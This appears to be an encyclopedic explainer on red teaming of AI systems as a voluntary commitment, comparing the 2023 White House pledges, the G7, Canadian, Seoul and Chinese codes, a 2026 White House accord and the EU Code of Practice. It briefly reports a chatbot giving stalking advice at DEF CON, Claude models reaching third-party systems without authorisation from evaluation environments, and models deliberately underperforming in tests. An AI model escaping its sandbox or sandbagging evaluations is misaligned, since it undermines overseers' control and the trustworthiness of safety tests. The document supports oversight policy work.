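# Red teaming as a voluntary commitment by AI developers

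## What is red teaming, and how did it become a promise?

Red teaming is the structured probing of an AI system to find harmful behaviour, vulnerabilities and ways to misuse it. Testers act as adversaries, for example by trying to get a chatbot to write malware or reveal another customer's data, so that the developer can fix weaknesses before somebody exploits them. Developers run these exercises with their own staff, outside experts, crowds of volunteers and other AI models. Since 2023, the leading developers have also promised governments and the public to run them, mostly without any law requiring it.

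### From war games to chatbots

Red teaming is much older than AI. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces it to *Kriegsspiel*, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army took up in 1812, in which blue pieces stood for Prussian forces and red pieces for the enemy. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) gives a later origin, in which the US military coined the term for exercises where some of its own forces acted as the enemy, with red standing for the Soviet Union. Both accounts can be true if the US military coined the term but the colour scheme came from the Prussian game.

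After the attacks of September 2001, the US Department of Defense set up formal red-team units, and instructors at Fort Leavenworth taught officers to challenge the assumptions in their own side's plans. Much of this work involved no attack. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, 2025) sorts the established methods into three groups: arguing the best case for a rival interpretation, acting out an attack or a failure, and probing a real system for weak points.

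Computer security adopted mainly the probing side of red teaming. The US National Security Agency used red teams to test classified systems in the 1980s, according to Majumdar and colleagues, and companies in the 1990s hired "tiger teams" for similar work. Companies had been more likely to threaten hackers than to thank them, but gradually came to see them as worth paying. In 1998 the US Senate invited members of the hacker collective L0pht to testify on security, and by the early 2010s Google and Facebook were rewarding outsiders who reported flaws.

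Microsoft set up a red team for AI in 2018. The team first looked for security holes, and later also for failures such as offensive or false output, which a system can produce without an intruder. Three laboratories published red-teaming exercises in 2022, before ChatGPT came out that November. Google DeepMind used one language model to write test questions for another. OpenAI brought in experts to look for bias, harassment and explicit content in its image generator DALL·E 2. Anthropic paid crowdworkers to provoke its models, and released 38,961 of their attacks with *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) for others to study, hoping to reach shared norms.

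The exercises soon moved closer to products. *What is Red Teaming?* (2023), from an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, describes several. OpenAI recruited 41 outside researchers and professionals to probe GPT-4. Microsoft, which built that model into Bing Chat, first had more than 20 of its own specialists explore the raw model, then more than 50 test the finished application in weekly rounds. The second group started from a list of known risks and still found new ones, which supports testing the product as well as the underlying model.

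Some people with a security background think the term's meaning has narrowed. Majumdar and colleagues argue that red teaming began as a way of questioning a whole plan, including whether to build the thing at all, and that AI developers have reduced it to looking for flaws in a model they have already built. A security practitioner interviewed by Singh and colleagues said the old job was "to tell you that you needed to have a risk assessment." This matters for the promises that followed because a developer can keep a promise to probe its model without anyone questioning the decision to release it.

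### How it differs from other tests

Red teaming is one kind of model evaluation, the general name for any systematic test of a model's abilities or behaviour. It sits among several neighbours that people often confuse with it. Suppose a developer worries that its chatbot will help stalkers:

| Test | What the testers do | In the stalking case |
|---|---|---|
| Red teaming | Search for failures that nobody has listed, changing tack as the system responds | Testers pose as a private investigator, then as a worried parent, and reword their requests until the chatbot explains how to track someone |
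| Benchmark | Put a fixed set of items to every model and apply one scoring rule | The chatbot gets 500 set questions about tracking people, and the score is the share it refuses |
| Capability evaluation | Measure how well the model can do a task, whether or not it would do it for a customer | With its refusals switched off, the model tries to work out a volunteer's location from public photographs |
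| Penetration test of the company's own network | Try to break into the company's computers | Hired hackers attempt to copy customers' chat logs |
| Bug bounty | Hunt for flaws in their own time, for a reward per valid report | A user sends in a prompt that defeats the refusals and collects a payment |
| Audit | Compare conduct or records with a stated standard | An auditor checks whether the developer tested for stalking before release, as its policy requires |

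In practice, red teaming and benchmarking inform each other. In 2023, Anthropic spent more than 150 hours with biosecurity experts who probed its model for help with biological weapons, then used their findings to build repeatable, quantitative capability evaluations. The red teamers worked out what was worth measuring, which someone has to do before a benchmark can be built. Once built, a benchmark can compare two models fairly, which is hard to do with a free-form search.

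Penetration testing is the practice closest to red teaming, since it also relies on a skilled person looking for a way in. Singh and colleagues distinguish the two by breadth. In their account, a security red team examines technology, people and procedures together, while a penetration test measures what an attacker could do through a given set of openings. By that distinction, much of what AI companies call red teaming is closer to a penetration test that uses plain-English prompts.

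*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier security writers who insisted that red teaming "is not an audit", because staff who think they are being audited share less about possible weaknesses. A public promise to red team makes this advice harder to follow, because once a government or a customer treats the results as proof of good conduct, the developer has a reason to prefer an exercise that finds little.

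NIST, the US standards institute, also distinguishes red teaming from field testing in its *Generative AI Profile* of July 2024. Field testing examines how people use and understand a system in the conditions where they will encounter it, and with large groups it can estimate how likely a harm is. Red teaming usually cannot, because the testers are trying to cause the failure. If a red team breaks a chatbot in an afternoon, this shows that the failure is possible, but very little about how often an ordinary user would run into it. In a pilot evaluation, NIST (2025) therefore ran model testing, red teaming and field testing separately and combined the results.

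### What the official definitions include

The best-known definition comes from *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023), which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023 and his successor has since rescinded. Section 3(d) defines AI red teaming as "a structured testing effort" to find flaws and weak points in an AI system. The rest of the definition mostly describes typical practice and gives examples. Testing "often" takes place in a controlled environment and with the developer, and dedicated teams using adversarial methods do it "most often". The flaws include harmful or discriminatory outputs, unforeseen or undesirable behaviour, limitations, and risks from misuse.

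Those adverbs make the definition loose. In *AI Hacking in the White House's Executive Order*, the Center for Cybersecurity Policy points out that it covers much more than security and does not strictly require adversarial attacks. It also does not require outsiders, a minimum effort or a published result. Feffer and colleagues list what the wording leaves open: which risks the exercise can catch, who should take part and with what resources, how to report the findings, and whether red teaming is enough on its own. They suspect it is better suited to rallying people than to making rules, and warn of "security theater".

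The Frontier Model Forum defined red teaming that same month as a structured process for probing AI systems and products to identify "harmful capabilities, outputs, or infrastructural threats". This definition is more explicit than the order about capabilities and infrastructure. A harmful capability is something the model can do, such as give expert help with a pathogen, even if its safeguards normally stop it. Infrastructural threats cover the data, servers and applications around the model. Unlike the order, the definition does not mention discrimination, although a biased answer could presumably count as a harmful output.

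NIST has worded its definition in more than one way. Its glossary entry for *artificial intelligence red-teaming* uses only the first sentence of the order's definition, which leaves out the list of harms. The *Generative AI Profile* adds inaccurate outputs to the harmful and discriminatory ones, and elsewhere adds the aims of finding out how a failure could occur and stress-testing the safeguards. According to NIST, red teaming can take place before or after release, and can be done by members of the public, experts, a mixture of both, or people working with an AI system.

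Another US agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, defines red teaming much more narrowly in *AI Red Teaming*, as "third-party safety and security evaluation of AI systems". That definition would exclude most of Microsoft's work on Bing Chat, which relied mainly on Microsoft's own staff and which the Frontier Model Forum presents as a model case. So one company can promise red teaming and mean a week of prompting by employees, another can mean a long examination by outsiders, and both can cite an official text in support.

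### How it entered policy in 2023

Governments took up red teaming when they wanted a safety measure but had no AI law that could require one. In July 2023, according to Mondaq's *AI Leaders Commit to White House Supported Guidelines*, US legislators were still gathering information and were not close to passing a national AI law, while the European Union was still negotiating its AI Act. The large developers already did red teaming, so promising it required little new work. Few experts objected. In a survey that Feffer and colleagues cite, 98% of respondents agreed that laboratories trying to build human-level AI should commission external red teams before deploying powerful models.

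On 3 May 2023, in a White House *Background Press Call on New Artificial Intelligence Announcements*, a senior official told reporters that red teaming had been "very successful in cybersecurity" and that the administration was now adapting it to language models. The official also wanted Congress to act. When a reporter asked whether the administration trusted the companies, given Silicon Valley's history with social media, the answer was that they had an important responsibility and that the government wanted to discuss how they would fulfil their pledges.

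In the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New Actions to Promote Responsible AI Innovation* (2023), seven developers (Anthropic, Google, Hugging Face, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Stability AI) pledged to open their models to public testing at DEF CON, a large hacker convention in Las Vegas. In July, before the event, leading companies gave the White House a broader set of voluntary commitments that included red teaming.

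The convention met in August. The organisers counted 2,244 participants (Business Wire, *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*), and Cohere and Meta had joined the companies supplying models. The *Generative Red Team Challenge Initial Data* show 164,208 messages, slightly fewer than that headline states, in 17,469 conversations, an average of about nine messages each. The organisers ran the event as a capture-the-flag contest, a hacking competition format in which players score points for each challenge they solve. The 21 challenges covered topics such as factual errors, bias and misdirection. Michigan Public (2023) reported that a participant named Glower posed as a private investigator looking for tips. The chatbot suggested secretly following the target with Apple AirTags and gave detailed instructions for tracking people on foot and through social media.

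Officials drew broad conclusions from the event while analysts were still working through the results. In *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks*, Mislove (2023) wrote for the White House science office that the event had shown external red teaming to be an effective way to identify new risks, and that it had helped create norms for continuous outside testing. His office had helped design the event. The event did show that thousands of people, many of them novices, could probe commercial models in public and in an orderly way. Nobody could have known that August whether the companies would fix the problems the players found.

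The organisers' event the following year was "less flashy and more procedural", according to *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024) from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Participants examined a single model with a common set of tools and practised reporting flaws properly.

By then the executive order had made part of the promise mandatory by requiring developers of the most powerful models to share their red-team results with the government. This requirement ended when the order did.

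### What "voluntary" can mean

In its loosest sense, a voluntary commitment is a public pledge. In the White House commitments of July 2023, for example, companies announced what they would do, and no regulator was responsible for checking that they did it. AGORA's database entry, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), classes the document as enacted by a private-sector company. Such a pledge can still have legal consequences. In *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023), the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine noted that a company that breaks a public promise may face action from the Federal Trade Commission, whose powers cover deceptive business practices. It also noted that the companies intended the pledge to last only until regulations covered "substantially the same issues".

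A company can also sign a code that someone else has written. For example, the government drafted Canada's 2023 code for advanced generative AI, and companies could choose whether to sign it. Signing fixes the wording, so a company cannot later redefine its promise. It also produces a public list of signatories, but does not by itself create a penalty for breaking the promise.

The third sense is stronger, and calling it "voluntary" can mislead. The EU's AI Act, adopted in May 2024, requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to carry out adversarial testing, among other duties. Developers can use the EU's Code of Practice, published in 2025, to show that they comply. They may decline to sign the code, but they must then satisfy the Act another way.

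## What do the voluntary codes ask developers to do?

On 21 July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to the White House, the first of which was red teaming. Other governments reused parts of the text within months, so its wording has had influence beyond the seven signatories.

### The White House commitments of July 2023

In the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, the companies promise that both their own staff and outsiders will red team their models or systems, looking for problems such as misuse, harm to society and threats to national security. A longer paragraph sets out what this involves. The companies will develop a "multi-faceted, specialized, and detailed red-teaming regime" for all major public releases of new models within scope, and will draw on independent domain experts. In designing the regime,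 they will give "significant attention" to five areas:

- biological, chemical and radiological risks, such as a model making it easier to design or obtain a weapon
- cyber capabilities, such as helping someone find and exploit a vulnerability
- the effects of connecting a model to other systems and tools, including physical systems it could control
- the capacity of a model to copy itself
- societal risks, such as bias and discrimination

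These areas need different tests. Thousands of volunteers can look for biased answers, as they did at DEF CON a few weeks later. To find out whether a model can copy itself, testers have to give it a computer and let it try. Testing for biological risks takes people who know which steps in making a weapon are hard, which is presumably why the companies promised to involve domain experts. Nuclear weapons are not on the list, although a company could test for nuclear risks under the general heading of national security.

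A red team may find abilities that the company wants to keep. The item on cyber capabilities says that they could also help defenders and "might be appropriate to include in a system". If testers show that a model can find a flaw in a bank's software, the company may treat this as a danger, a selling point or both.

The first commitment requires companies to disclose their red-teaming and safety procedures. The sixth requires them to publish a report for every significant new public release within scope. The report should give the results of any adversarial testing the company did to judge whether the model was fit to deploy, and describe its other safety evaluations. A company may withhold findings on dangerous capabilities if publishing them would be irresponsible. This exception is reasonable, since a full account of how a model helped with a pathogen could itself help someone do harm.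 But the company decides when to use the exception, which is most likely to apply to the results that outsiders most need to see.

The red-teaming commitment does not include a date or stage for testing. It most naturally means testing before release, because the introduction refers to a duty to make sure products are safe before the public gets them, and testing fitness for deployment afterwards makes little sense. Still, a company could start a week before launch, or give testers an early version that differs from the one customers will use.

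In the fourth commitment, the companies also acknowledge that systems may have weaknesses "even after robust red-teaming", and promise bounties, contests or prizes for outsiders who report them. They can meet this commitment by adding AI systems to an existing bug bounty programme.

The red-teaming commitment's biggest omission is a promise to act on the results. A company could red team a model, find that it gives useful help with a nerve agent, publish a brief account and release the model unchanged. That would break the spirit of the introduction but meet all the commitment's specific requirements.

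### Which models counted, and what changed in September

The July commitments' promises about particular models cover only generative systems that are "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The text gives GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2 and Titan as examples of that frontier, along with DALL-E 2 for images. These promises therefore excluded every model on the market that July.

The meaning of "current" is unclear here. If it means July 2023, the threshold is fixed, and almost every leading model since then has exceeded it. If the threshold rises as the industry advances, only a release that beats every rival's best model counts, so a company has no duty to red team a new model that comes a close second. The word "overall" is also a problem, because a specialised model could be mediocre in general but very good at designing proteins.

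Eight more companies made commitments to the White House on 12 September 2023. The Verge's *More companies commit to the White House AI safety accord* lists them as Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. The wording they agreed to, in the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, covers models more powerful overall than each company's own "current most advanced model", whereas the earlier wording used the industry frontier.

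Suppose the best model in the industry scores 90 on some agreed measure of general ability, and a company whose best model scores 50 releases one that scores 70. The red teaming commitment would cover the new model under the September wording, because it beats the company's previous best, but not under the July wording, because it falls short of the industry's best. Most of the September signatories were not competing to build the most powerful general-purpose model, so the July limit would have required almost nothing of them.

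The September limit can also be the looser of the two, because it refers to the most advanced model a company has produced, released or not. On a literal reading, a company that keeps a stronger model for internal use could sell anything weaker without red teaming it, though probably no one intended this. Under either wording, a company could also skip red teaming for the smaller, cheaper versions of its top model, even though far more people may use them.

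The September text adds other qualifications to the July text. Companies need to consider the five areas only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case", so a company that makes an image editor does not have to test whether the model can copy itself. Red teaming must also be consistent with privacy laws, regulations and contractual obligations. The reference to contracts might matter in practice, because companies negotiate their own contracts and could agree to terms that keep testers out. The provisions on domain experts, bounties and the duty to publish did not change. Apple joined the commitments in July 2024.

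### The G7 code

In July 2023 the White House said it would work with allies on an international code of conduct. The G7 governments published one on 30 October, the day President Biden signed his executive order. The *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* lists eleven actions for organisations that build the most advanced systems. The G7 describes the code as voluntary guidance. Companies, universities, civil society groups and public bodies "may endorse" it, but it has no list of signatories.

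Red teaming is less prominent in this code than in the White House text. The first action is to identify, evaluate and mitigate risks using "diverse internal and independent external testing measures", with red teaming as one example. An organisation could rely on benchmarks and capability evaluations instead and still follow the code. Yet under the third action, transparency reports should include the results of red teaming done to decide whether a system is fit to move "beyond the development stage". The drafters seem to have assumed that every organisation would do red teaming, although this item is also in a list of examples.

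The code is clearer than the White House text about timing. Organisations should test each system in secure environments and at several checkpoints in its life, particularly before release. They should also keep looking for vulnerabilities after release, and the G7 encourages them to consider bounties and prizes.

It also asks organisations to take "appropriate" steps after a test to mitigate the risks and vulnerabilities they identify, and to document what they did. A separate passage says they should not develop or deploy systems that undermine democratic values, facilitate terrorism or pose substantial risks to safety, security and human rights. But the code does not link that passage to test results, so it is hard to tell what a red team would have to find to make a release unacceptable.

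The code's list of risks is longer than the White House's and repeats much of it closely, including the remark about defensive uses of cyber capabilities. It adds nuclear weapons, models that train other models, interference with critical infrastructure, disinformation, breaches of privacy, and the risk of a chain reaction that could affect "an entire city". Organisations should pay attention to these risks "as appropriate". Because the list is so long and leaves so much discretion, two developers could both follow the code while testing for almost entirely different things.

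### Canada's code

Canada published its own code a month before the G7 did. The Government of Canada's *Minister Champagne launches voluntary code of conduct* (2023) announced on 27 September that the code was effective immediately, and said that organisations "are encouraged to apply" its measures. The code itself, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Voluntary Code of Conduct on the Responsible Development and Management* (2023), is firmer, because signatories "commit to adopting" the measures.

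The Canadian code's measures serve six outcomes (OECD, 2026). One is "validity and robustness", and the other five are safety, transparency, accountability, fairness and human oversight. Red teaming belongs under validity and robustness, where developers promise to use adversarial testing to identify vulnerabilities, along with various other tests before deployment and benchmarking against recognised standards. Misuse comes under safety, where signatories promise to assess foreseeable harms, including harm from malicious use. That assessment doesn't have to involve red teaming. The Canadian code therefore treats red teaming mainly as a way to test a system's robustness, unlike the White House text, which treats it mainly as a way to find out whether a system is dangerous.

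Canada also separates developers, who build systems, from managers, who put them into operation. Only developers have to red team. A bank that runs a customer-service chatbot on another company's model would presumably count as a manager, and could leave the red teaming to its supplier. Microsoft's testers found new risks in the finished Bing Chat, which suggests that exempting managers leaves a gap.

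Canada's voluntary code is more demanding than the White House commitments in two respects. It covers general-purpose generative systems even if they don't surpass the frontier, and it commits developers to third-party audits before they release systems that the public can use. Hemmadi reported in *Cohere, Coveo, Ada sign on to Ottawa’s voluntary code for generative AI* that the main guardrails companies had accepted were red teaming, watermarking and audits.

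Six organisations joined the 40 existing signatories in March 2025, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada moves toward safe and responsible artificial intelligence* (2025). The six included the chipmaker Intel, the bank CIBC and a payments company. Many organisations of this kind are more likely to use a model than to train one, so the total of 46 signatories overstates how many companies have promised to do red teaming.

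### The Seoul commitments

The UK government published *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) on 21 May 2024, during a summit it co-hosted with South Korea. The first 16 signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu AI. The group was much wider than the one the White House had assembled, with companies from China, France, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. Four more companies had joined by February 2025.

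The companies begin by affirming a list of existing good practices that includes red teaming. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* gives the list, which also includes protecting unreleased model weights and rewarding outsiders who report problems. Several items come almost unchanged from the White House text, but the red teaming has a narrower aim, which is to probe frontier models for "severe and novel threats". It no longer covers bias and discrimination, although the companies still promise to prioritise research on societal risks.

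The Seoul commitments added a promise not to develop or deploy a model if no mitigation can bring its risks below set thresholds. Each company must define the thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable, explain how it will keep its models below them, and publish all this in a safety framework. Longterm Wiki, an online reference work, summarises the result as a commitment not to develop or deploy models that exceed the thresholds, which sounds stricter than it is because it omits the company's chance to reduce the risk first.

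For example, a company might decide that it would be intolerable for its model to give a novice serious help in producing a known pathogen. If a red team then finds a jailbreak that makes the model do so, the company can retrain the model to refuse, add a filter that blocks such answers, or restrict the feature to approved laboratories. It may deploy the model if it judges that one of these measures brings the risk low enough. Otherwise, it has promised not to deploy the model or, in extreme cases, not to develop it.

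This gives a red-team finding much more force than it had in 2023, but the company still writes the threshold, decides whether the jailbreak means that the model has crossed it, and judges whether the filter is good enough. A company that sets the threshold at mass casualties, without describing what evidence would count, has a great deal of discretion in deciding whether a model has crossed it.

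The Seoul commitments also start the assessment earlier, with companies promising to assess risks before deployment and, as appropriate, before and during training. Waiting until release would be too late if the danger comes from the company's own use of a model or from someone stealing it. The July 2023 commitment to red team covered only public releases.

The companies did not, however, repeat the White House promise to publish the results of adversarial testing for each significant release. Their safety framework has to be public, and they originally promised to produce it before the next summit, in France. They also agreed to be transparent about how they carry out the commitments, except where this would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree out of proportion to the benefit. They must explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing risks, so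 a company that involves none can comply by saying so.

### China's industry commitments

In December 2024 China's AI Industry Alliance, a trade body with close links to the government, published safety commitments that 17 companies signed. The signatories included Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei and Zhipu AI. Zhipu AI had also signed the Seoul commitments. The companies promised to set up safety teams, test their models (including by red teaming), protect data and infrastructure, be more open about their safety measures and support research on frontier risks.

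The overlap with the Western texts is striking because the governments agree on little else, though red teaming may have been as easy to promise in China as in the United States. The alliance's commitments do not appear to include risk thresholds like those in the Seoul commitments. Details such as whether outsiders must take part, and at what stage, are harder to establish than for texts that governments issued in English.

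### The White House accord of September 2026

President Trump and six technology executives signed the latest text at the White House on 29 September 2026. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists the executives as Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk, whose company xAI is now part of SpaceX. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) cites reports that Zuckerberg drafted the text, and says Microsoft and Amazon attended but did not sign. Microsoft and Amazon had both signed the earlier commitments in July 2023 and at Seoul.

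News reports use two titles for the document, the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" and the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". In the first title, "super intelligence" means AI in general, and is President Trump's preferred name for it (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*).

Companies that train and deploy frontier models agree to four layers of "controls and audits", which Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) describes in detail:

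1. Internal controls monitor the capabilities and alignment of models during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They must also ensure that models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team makes sure that the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended, and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether they work as intended.
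4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the people running the controls and from the internal and external auditors, and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

Neither this account nor the step-by-step description in Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) mentions red teaming. The outside check is an assessment of the company's controls and need not involve any attacks.

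A company might have a filter that should block questions about nerve agents. An auditor could confirm that the filter is switched on, that it logs blocked requests and that someone reads the log, and conclude that the control is operating as intended. A red team would try to get a recipe past the filter. An outside evaluator may well decide that attacking a control is the best way to find out whether it works. The accord allows this, but it equally allows an evaluator to only inspect records and interview staff.

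The accord is stronger than the 2023 commitments in other ways. It covers training as well as deployment, gives the board a specific role, and requires companies to fix the problems their checks find. The concern about models getting into other systems also follows real incidents. Mascellino notes that Anthropic had reported four cases of Claude models accessing third-party systems without authorisation after reaching the internet from evaluation environments, and that Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed testing incidents. In those cases the testing itself created a hazard. Of the earlier texts, the G7 code came closest to anticipating this by asking for secure test environments.

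As far as the reports on the accord show, it drops the duty to publish. The results go to the board committee, while customers and the public are supposed to gain confidence from knowing that the four layers exist. Rugaber and colleagues found that the companies were already taking some of the steps or had promised them before, and that some experts objected to the vague language. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, adds that the White House announced no way to enforce the accord. President Trump called it "morally binding". The signatories accepted that it might make sense to turn the steps into law over time.

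The accord had no dates at first. On 3 December 2026 the administration's AI task force met the six companies and announced some, which The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reported:

| What each company agreed to do | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up a team of its own staff to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
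| Explain publicly how it will introduce internal controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to convene an independent board committee to check compliance | 31 January 2027 |

It is a little odd that the companies are due to hire auditors a month before they need minimum standards for the controls the auditors will assess. The companies have said only that they "will aim" for their board committees to meet by the day the standards are due, and the committees may have little to review by then. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) points out that no date applies to the audits themselves. A company could hire an auditor on 31 December, receive its first report two years later and still have met every deadline.

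### The texts side by side

The table compares the promises as written. It treats the two White House texts of 2023 as one, since they differ mainly in which models they cover.

| Text | Who tests | For what | When | Which models | What the developer publishes | Must it act on a result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House, 2023 | Staff and outsiders, including independent domain experts | Biological, chemical and radiological risks, cyber capabilities, tool use, self-copying, societal risks | Before release, by implication | July: stronger than the industry frontier. September: stronger than the company's own best | Red-teaming procedures and results of adversarial testing | No specific duty |
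| G7, 2023 | Internal and independent external testers | The White House areas, plus nuclear weapons, infrastructure, disinformation, privacy and others | At several checkpoints, especially before release | The most advanced AI systems | Red-teaming results, as one example of what to report | Should mitigate risks, with no threshold |
| Canada, 2023 | Developers, plus third-party auditors for public systems | Vulnerabilities | Audits of public systems before release, no stage fixed for red teaming | General-purpose generative systems | Capabilities and limitations | Should mitigate in proportion to the risk, with no threshold |
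| Seoul, 2024 | Internal and external testers | Severe and novel threats | Risk assessment before deployment and, as appropriate, before and during training | Frontier models and systems | A safety framework | Yes, if the risk passes the company's own threshold |
| China's AI Industry Alliance, 2024 | The companies, with the role of outsiders unclear | Safety and security threats | Unclear | Signatories' models | Safety measures, in general terms | No apparent threshold |
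| White House accord, 2026 | An internal team and an external auditor or evaluator, both checking controls | Whether the controls work, including those for cyber, biological and chemical threats | During training and deployment | Frontier models | No reported duty | Must fix problems, with no threshold |

Between 2023 and 2026, the American promises became firmer about fixing problems and weaker about disclosing them to the public. A company that signed only the 2023 commitments should publish its red-teaming results but has no specific duty to act on them, while one that signed only the 2026 accord should act on its results but has no specific duty to publish them.

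Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have signed both, as well as the Seoul commitments, and signing a later commitment does not cancel an earlier one. The 2023 pledge runs until regulations replace it. No US federal law has done so, so on the plainest reading these companies are still committed to red teaming new models within scope and publishing the results. They might reply that the EU's AI Act now covers the same issues, because the 2023 text does not specify which jurisdiction's regulations would count.

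### What none of the texts defines

None of these texts sets a minimum amount of testing, although the amount can determine what a red team finds. Suppose a jailbreak works once in every 500 attempts on average, and each attempt is independent. A team that makes 50 attempts has about a 10% chance of seeing it work, while a team that makes 5,000 is almost certain to see it. Both teams could truthfully report that they had red teamed the model, but the one that did less testing would probably report better results.

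The codes also leave open how much access testers should get. A company might let outsiders examine the model with its safeguards switched off, give them the finished product with some technical documents, or give them only what a paying customer gets. Testing without safeguards helps to show what the model could do if someone stole it or removed its refusals, while testing the finished product shows whether the safeguards work. None of the codes requires both kinds of testing or requires a company to disclose which it chose.

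The White House, the G7 and the signatories of the 2026 accord all use the word "independent" without defining it. It could exclude only the developer's employees, or also consultants who depend on the developer for their next contract. The dispute over who may audit AI companies is largely about which people the word should exclude.

There is also no common standard for failing a red-team test. A red team given enough time will nearly always get a model to do something it should not, so a rule that any successful attack blocks release would stop nearly every release. Companies therefore have to decide which failures to accept. They could set a maximum attack success rate, count only attacks that a novice could carry out, or compare the help a model gives with what a search engine already provides. At Seoul, the companies agreed that some results must stop a release, but each could choose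 its own measure, so the same finding could keep one company's model off the market while a competitor released a similar one.

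## What does the EU Code of Practice add?

The European Commission published the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice on 10 July 2025. Unlike the codes described so far, it is backed by a binding law. It also gives far more detail about how to test, how long to spend and whom to involve.

### How a voluntary code fits with a binding law

Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers to carry out and document adversarial testing using state-of-the-art methods, but only for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". This means risk that comes specifically from very advanced capabilities and could cause harm across the EU, for example to public health or security. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating point operations (individual calculations). A developer can try to persuade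 the Commission that a model above this threshold is not among the most advanced, and the Commission can add a model below it that is just as capable or has as much impact.

Article 55 does not specify how much adversarial testing is enough or who should do it. The code's safety and security chapter specifies both. CSET described this chapter as the clearest account so far of how the EU expects frontier developers to test their models. The code's other two chapters cover transparency and copyright.

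*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission) promises less paperwork and more legal certainty to companies that sign and follow the code. According to the law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), the Commission will focus on checking whether signatories follow the code. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that signatories could also expect smaller fines. However, the law firm DAC Beachcroft points out that following the code does not create a legal presumption of compliance with the AI Act.

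A company that does not sign must explain why its "alternative adequate means" of complying are good enough, and the Commission then assesses its arguments. If such a company relied on 30 specialists on its own staff and invited no outsiders, it could cite *Recital 114*, one of the Act's explanatory notes. The recital refers to "internal or independent external testing", which suggests that internal testing can be enough. A signatory would have to bring in outside evaluators unless an exemption applied. This requirement for outside evaluators is probably the code's most important addition to existing law on red teaming.

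### Who signed and who refused

The Commission's page on the code lists 21 companies that signed all of it, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Many of the others, such as the telecoms company Fastweb, are unlikely to have a model with systemic risk. The independent experts who chaired the safety chapter's drafting assumed that the chapter's duties would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies, so the number of signatories is a poor measure of how many companies have promised to test in this way.

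xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. It called the requirements in the rest of the code and the Act "profoundly detrimental to innovation", according to The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). So it objected least to the part that covers red teaming.

Meta refused to sign any of the code. *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) quotes the company's global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, as saying that the code created legal uncertainties for developers and that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". Meta had signed the White House and Seoul commitments, which no regulator oversaw. Alibaba and DeepSeek, which signed China's industry commitments in 2024, are not on the Commission's list of signatories either.

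### What Appendix 3 requires of the tests

The code's Safety and Security chapter lists red teaming as one example of model evaluation, alongside benchmarks, simulations and studies of how much a model helps people perform a dangerous task. Signatories therefore have some choice of method, but their evaluations must include open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour and must check whether safeguards hold up under attack. A company would probably need red teaming to do both.

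Appendix 3 sets the standards for these evaluations, which a company must carry out at least before it puts a model on the market. The first standard is scientific rigour, which means that results should be accurate within the test, informative about conditions outside it, and reproducible. If a red team gets a chatbot to explain how to grow a pathogen, the team should check that the explanation is correct, find out whether the attack works on the version customers will use, and record the attack well enough for somebody else to repeat it. Red teaming is hard to reproduce because good testers improvise, but they can save their transcripts and rerun a successful prompt a few hundred times to estimate its attack success rate.

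The appendix also covers elicitation, the work of bringing out a model's full abilities. Companies must use state-of-the-art techniques to minimise the risk that a test understates what the model can do, including the risk that the model deliberately underperforms. Testers might fine-tune the model, connect it to tools or give it more computing time for each answer. Their methods must at least match the skills of the people likely to misuse the model and the conditions in which customers are expected to use it.

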